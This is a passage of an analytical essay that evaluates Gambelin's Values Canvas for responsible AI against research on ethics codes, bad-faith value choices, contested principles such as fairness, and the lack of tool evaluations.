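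On Pondering AI, Nevala asked Gambelin about feedback and outcomes from companies using the canvas. Gambelin answered with impressions from her whole career. She said that the quality of the new product ideas had surprised her from the start, and that in every engagement somebody tells her they have fallen in love with the technology again because they finally understand what they are building. That could matter a lot to a manager who struggles to keep engineers. But people tend to be kind to a consultant at the end of a project, and the builders' enthusiasm is weak evidence of how the product affects its users.

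The strongest endorsement is from Geoff Schaefer, head of responsible AI at the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. He calls the canvas one of the few frameworks he has seen that make responsible AI "more practical rather than more abstract". Schaefer is well placed to compare frameworks, but his praise appears on Kogan Page's sales page, and he doesn't say that he or his firm has used this one. The publisher also lists several awards, including bronze medals from the Axiom Business Book Awards and Foreword Indies, but the judges were assessing the book, not testing the canvas.

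The book's case studies from IKEA, Nvidia, Rolls-Royce and NatWest Group support its broader advice on responsible AI. Kogan Page, the publisher, doesn't claim that any of these companies used the canvas, so their inclusion isn't evidence that they did.

Early readers on NetGalley, a site where reviewers get advance copies, mostly discuss who the book is for. One, who has more than twenty years' experience in digital work, including at Microsoft, found it good for a beginner but probably not for someone with that background. Another praised it for explaining AI to lay people without jargon. A third expected a book for practitioners but found it was for executives. These comments fit Gambelin's own account of her audience, but none of the three reviewers describes filling in the canvas.

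The closest independent evidence is about the Data Ethics Canvas, a project-level tool from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl interviewed 22 of its users in early 2025 for *Brokering Ethics*. Users liked having everything on one page, and one said that a "playbook" put them off because it was called a book. The canvas gave people a shared vocabulary and a reason to raise awkward questions, and some technical staff who had no interest in ethics became interested.

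Outcomes varied widely. Two interviewees had seen the tool help to stop a project, and five had seen it help one go ahead by showing how to deal with people's concerns. But workshop leaders often didn't know whether anyone had acted on the results, several people found sessions of one to three hours too short, and nobody described a formal evaluation. The true results are probably less favourable than these findings, because most interviewees were champions of the tool, seven worked for the institute, and two of the three researchers work there part-time.

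The Values Canvas might do better on follow-up, because it has a pillar for process and Gambelin wants each gap to lead to a budget. But it could have the same problem. In Worth and colleagues' interviews, good results depended heavily on a skilled facilitator or a determined person inside the organisation, and a company that downloads a free template may have neither.

### Convenient values and bad faith

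A company that chooses its own values can choose ones that don't restrict what it does. Suppose an online casino chooses innovation and customer choice. It defines them carefully, trains its staff, rewards them for new ideas and fills in all nine boxes of the canvas. It then uses AI to find the customers who are least able to stop gambling and sends them offers, which they are free to decline. The casino has followed the method correctly, and the canvas has probably made it better organised.

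Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices*, a 2025 literature review, cites a 1999 study of the Fortune 1000 by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, which found that most firms had adopted ethics policies and codes but differed greatly in how far they put them into practice. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains that vague commitments attract developers because signing up requires nothing of them and can improve their reputation at once. Such commitments may also give politicians a reason not to regulate.

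When Byford asked about bad intentions, Gambelin accepted that people can corrupt any process. She recommends testing as a safeguard against badly chosen values. She said that she doesn't write for people who mean harm, and that catching them is a job for regulators and non-profits. She also expects manipulative products to fail eventually because users tire of them, and cites Facebook, which she says the youngest generations no longer use.

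The Facebook example is weak because many young people who lost interest in Facebook moved to other apps designed to hold their attention, including Instagram, which the same company owns. Testing is a better answer, but mainly for honest firms. The casino would choose whom to consult, and plenty of its customers enjoy gambling and would approve of both values.

Leaving bad actors to regulators is reasonable, since no template can reveal its user's motives. But this means a completed canvas is no evidence of good faith, and a customer or an inspector should want to see what the company has refused to do. Mittelstadt's worry also complicates the reliance on regulators, because they can't catch much if voluntary promises lead governments to give them no powers. He was writing before the EU AI Act, and in Europe at least the promises didn't prevent a law.

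The canvas helps an honest company avoid a careless choice, but the objection about bad faith still holds. Before choosing any values, a company that wanted to guard against its own self-interest could set some limits, such as people's legal rights and a short list of things it will never do to a customer.

### Values too general to settle a case

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had converged on a set much like the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt compared the two fields to see whether principles were likely to work as well for AI as they had for medicine. He found four things that doctors have and AI developers lack:

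- a common aim, the patient's health, with a duty to put the patient's interests first
- a long professional history that has produced detailed norms of good conduct
- proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and codes revised over many years
- legal and professional penalties, including the loss of a licence

Doctors seldom reason directly from principles when they treat someone. They follow hospital policies and precedents from similar cases, which already take the principles into account. An AI developer told to be fair has much less guidance of this kind.

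Mittelstadt calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", a philosopher's term for ideas that reasonable people interpret in conflicting ways. Suppose a bank's model scores 1,000 loan applicants from each of two neighbourhoods and applies the same cut-off to all. It approves 600 from the richer neighbourhood and 400 from the poorer one. One manager calls this fair because everyone faced the same standard, while another calls it unfair because people in the poorer neighbourhood have lower scores partly due to past difficulty getting credit. The managers can't settle the disagreement by appealing to the bank's commitment to fairness, because both already believe in fairness.

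Gambelin answers that definitions should be layered and living. This helps, because it makes the bank choose a meaning for its loan product. Mittelstadt similarly recommends that researchers and companies study real systems case by case, use them to make principles more specific, and build up precedents. A company that kept good records of its revisions would create, on a small scale, the kind of history he finds missing.

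But a written definition doesn't show which manager is right. Mittelstadt argues that each step from a principle to a working rule needs its own justification, so broad agreement on the principle doesn't support the rule. In a company, the more senior manager may simply win. The canvas answers this objection in part. It makes the bank decide and leave a record that others can challenge, but it gives the bank no grounds for the decision. Mittelstadt doesn't expect any method to end such disputes, and thinks companies should welcome them as a sign of serious thought.

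Reid Blackman, another philosopher who advises companies on AI, proposes that a company start with its "ethical nightmares", the outcomes it most wants to avoid, rather than its values. People who can't agree on what fairness requires may agree at once that their hiring tool must never reject women for being women. Such an outcome is also specific enough for engineers to test for.

However, a company can list only the nightmares it can imagine, and a list of disasters gives designers no idea what would be good to build. Gambelin would probably say that her protecting half already does this work, since she too puts risk first. A team could easily combine the two methods by writing three or four nightmares under each value and checking whether its definition rules them out. Living definitions improve after a case has gone wrong, but the nightmares would give the team some cases to learn from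 before anyone gets hurt.

### Stated values and actual conduct

Defining a value precisely may still not change what people do. According to Mittelstadt, McNamara and colleagues (2018) found that the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, had little effect on the day-to-day decisions of software professionals and students. Donald Sull and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between the values that large companies publish and how well employees think their companies live up to them. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies on codes and professional behaviour. It found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation had embedded the code in its culture and actively enforced it.

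That last result supports Gambelin, who complains that companies display their values without acting on them. More recent support comes from *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (Maile, Brooks and colleagues, 2025). Between June 2021 and March 2022, the researchers interviewed 30 employees of five British technology businesses, from a multinational internet provider to a small recruitment start-up, for about an hour each. Most interviewees knew their company's values well and talked about them at length. This surprised the lead author, whose earlier research had found that professionals knew little about their codes.

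The interviewees said values worked because colleagues and managers set visible examples, the values described the company accurately, and people personally believed in them. One employee said the culture had "antibodies" against self-promotion, and that newcomers from big American technology firms could struggle with it. When someone behaved selfishly, people would remark in the corridor that it wasn't very collaborative. Two interviewees were unconvinced. A graduate recruit called the values "corporate garb" with little substance, and the founder of one of the companies called them "corporatey things".

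There are good reasons for caution about this study. Contacts at each company helped recruit the interviewees, who described their own conduct to researchers openly interested in character and values. The values they discussed were mostly teamwork, challenging the status quo and putting customers first, and an employee can work well in a team while building a system that treats people unfairly. It is also uncertain whether the values cause good conduct. If the best values describe how a company already behaves, and people who dislike them leave or never join, the values may reflect good conduct more than they produce it. Maile and colleagues show that values can become part of working life, but not that they improve what a company makes.

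The newest evidence is less encouraging. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) summarises interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could easily identify problems such as unfair automated decisions, and many could describe the safeguards they wanted. But they felt unable to introduce these safeguards because deadlines were tight, their employers rewarded speed, and raising a concern could damage a career. The lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, concludes that training individual engineers harder won't make a difference.

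Earlier findings are similar. Researchers at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, interviewed people who worked on AI ethics in private companies and reported in a 2023 brief that firms rarely gave ethics teams enough resources or power. Ruster lists four common barriers to responsible AI: a lack of power to act, organisational culture, the belief that technology is neutral, and the habit of dividing work into modules, which leaves each team feeling responsible only for its own part.

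Of the four objections, the canvas answers this one best, through its motivate element and process pillar. Gambelin designed it for companies whose values have no effect, and the research supports her view that incentives and procedures matter more than statements. But the research doesn't support all nine boxes equally. If the Manchester engineers are typical, a company that begins with a training course is teaching people what they already know. It would do better to start with targets and with checkpoints that can stop a launch.

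The canvas also depends on someone senior enough to change those things. An engineer can fill in the page and find the motivate box empty, but have no power over anyone's bonus. It makes sense, then, that Gambelin writes for executives, but they often set the deadlines that keep engineers from raising concerns.

### Untested tools and missing people

Many other responsible AI tools, like the Values Canvas, lack an evaluation. For *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) started with 243 tools, removed those that didn't fit their definition, and chose 27 of different kinds for close study. They then analysed 37 publications that discussed evaluations of these tools. Most evaluations were small, qualitative studies of usability. Few examined whether using a tool caused the change its makers wanted. For seven of the 27 tools, the researchers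 found no evidence of use.

A tool can pass a usability test and still be useless. Berman and colleagues also found that evaluators tended to check whether a tool suited existing ways of working, although many of these tools are meant to change them. Evaluations of the Values Canvas run the same risk, because Gambelin advises companies to choose solutions that suit their culture. In a satisfaction survey, users would give the highest marks to a canvas that hadn't required anyone to work differently.

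Gambelin has offered no direct reply on this point beyond her clients' experiences. A proper test would be difficult but possible. Berman and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from education, where researchers compare schools that adopt a new curriculum with similar schools that don't. A large insurer with 20 regional offices could introduce the canvas in 10 of them, chosen at random. After a year, it could compare how often each group had changed or stopped an AI project, and how much the wording of a claim still affected its treatment. Staff would move between offices and talk to each other, which would make the difference between the groups less clear, but the comparison would still be more informative than testimonials.

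In workshops with 17 AI researchers, Sadek and colleagues studied how responsible AI toolkits could draw on value sensitive design. They found that collaborative features, worked examples and open-ended prompts helped the researchers understand values and build them into AI systems. The canvas has some of these features, since a team can fill it in together and its boxes are open-ended. But better understanding among researchers is only an early step, and the example of the Manchester engineers suggests that little may follow from it.

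The participants in those workshops were also people who build AI, and companies often use such tools without involving the people AI affects. In Worth and colleagues' study, nearly all users of the Data Ethics Canvas worked through it only with colleagues, and only a couple of interviewees had examples that included outsiders. This happened even though that canvas has prompts about the people a project affects, whom the three guiding questions of the Values Canvas don't mention.

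Gambelin wants companies to test their values externally and seek advice from people who know the field. This partly answers the objection, but both steps are consultation, and the company can ignore what it hears. The experts may also not be the people at risk. For example, a nurse practitioner can explain how nurses will use a note-taking tool but may not know what patients would want it to leave out.

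So the canvas doesn't resolve the lack of testing, and it addresses the missing people only if a company deliberately includes them. The insurer could do this without adding a tenth box, by inviting claimants who write poor English to help define fairness and set the limit that determines whether an update goes live.
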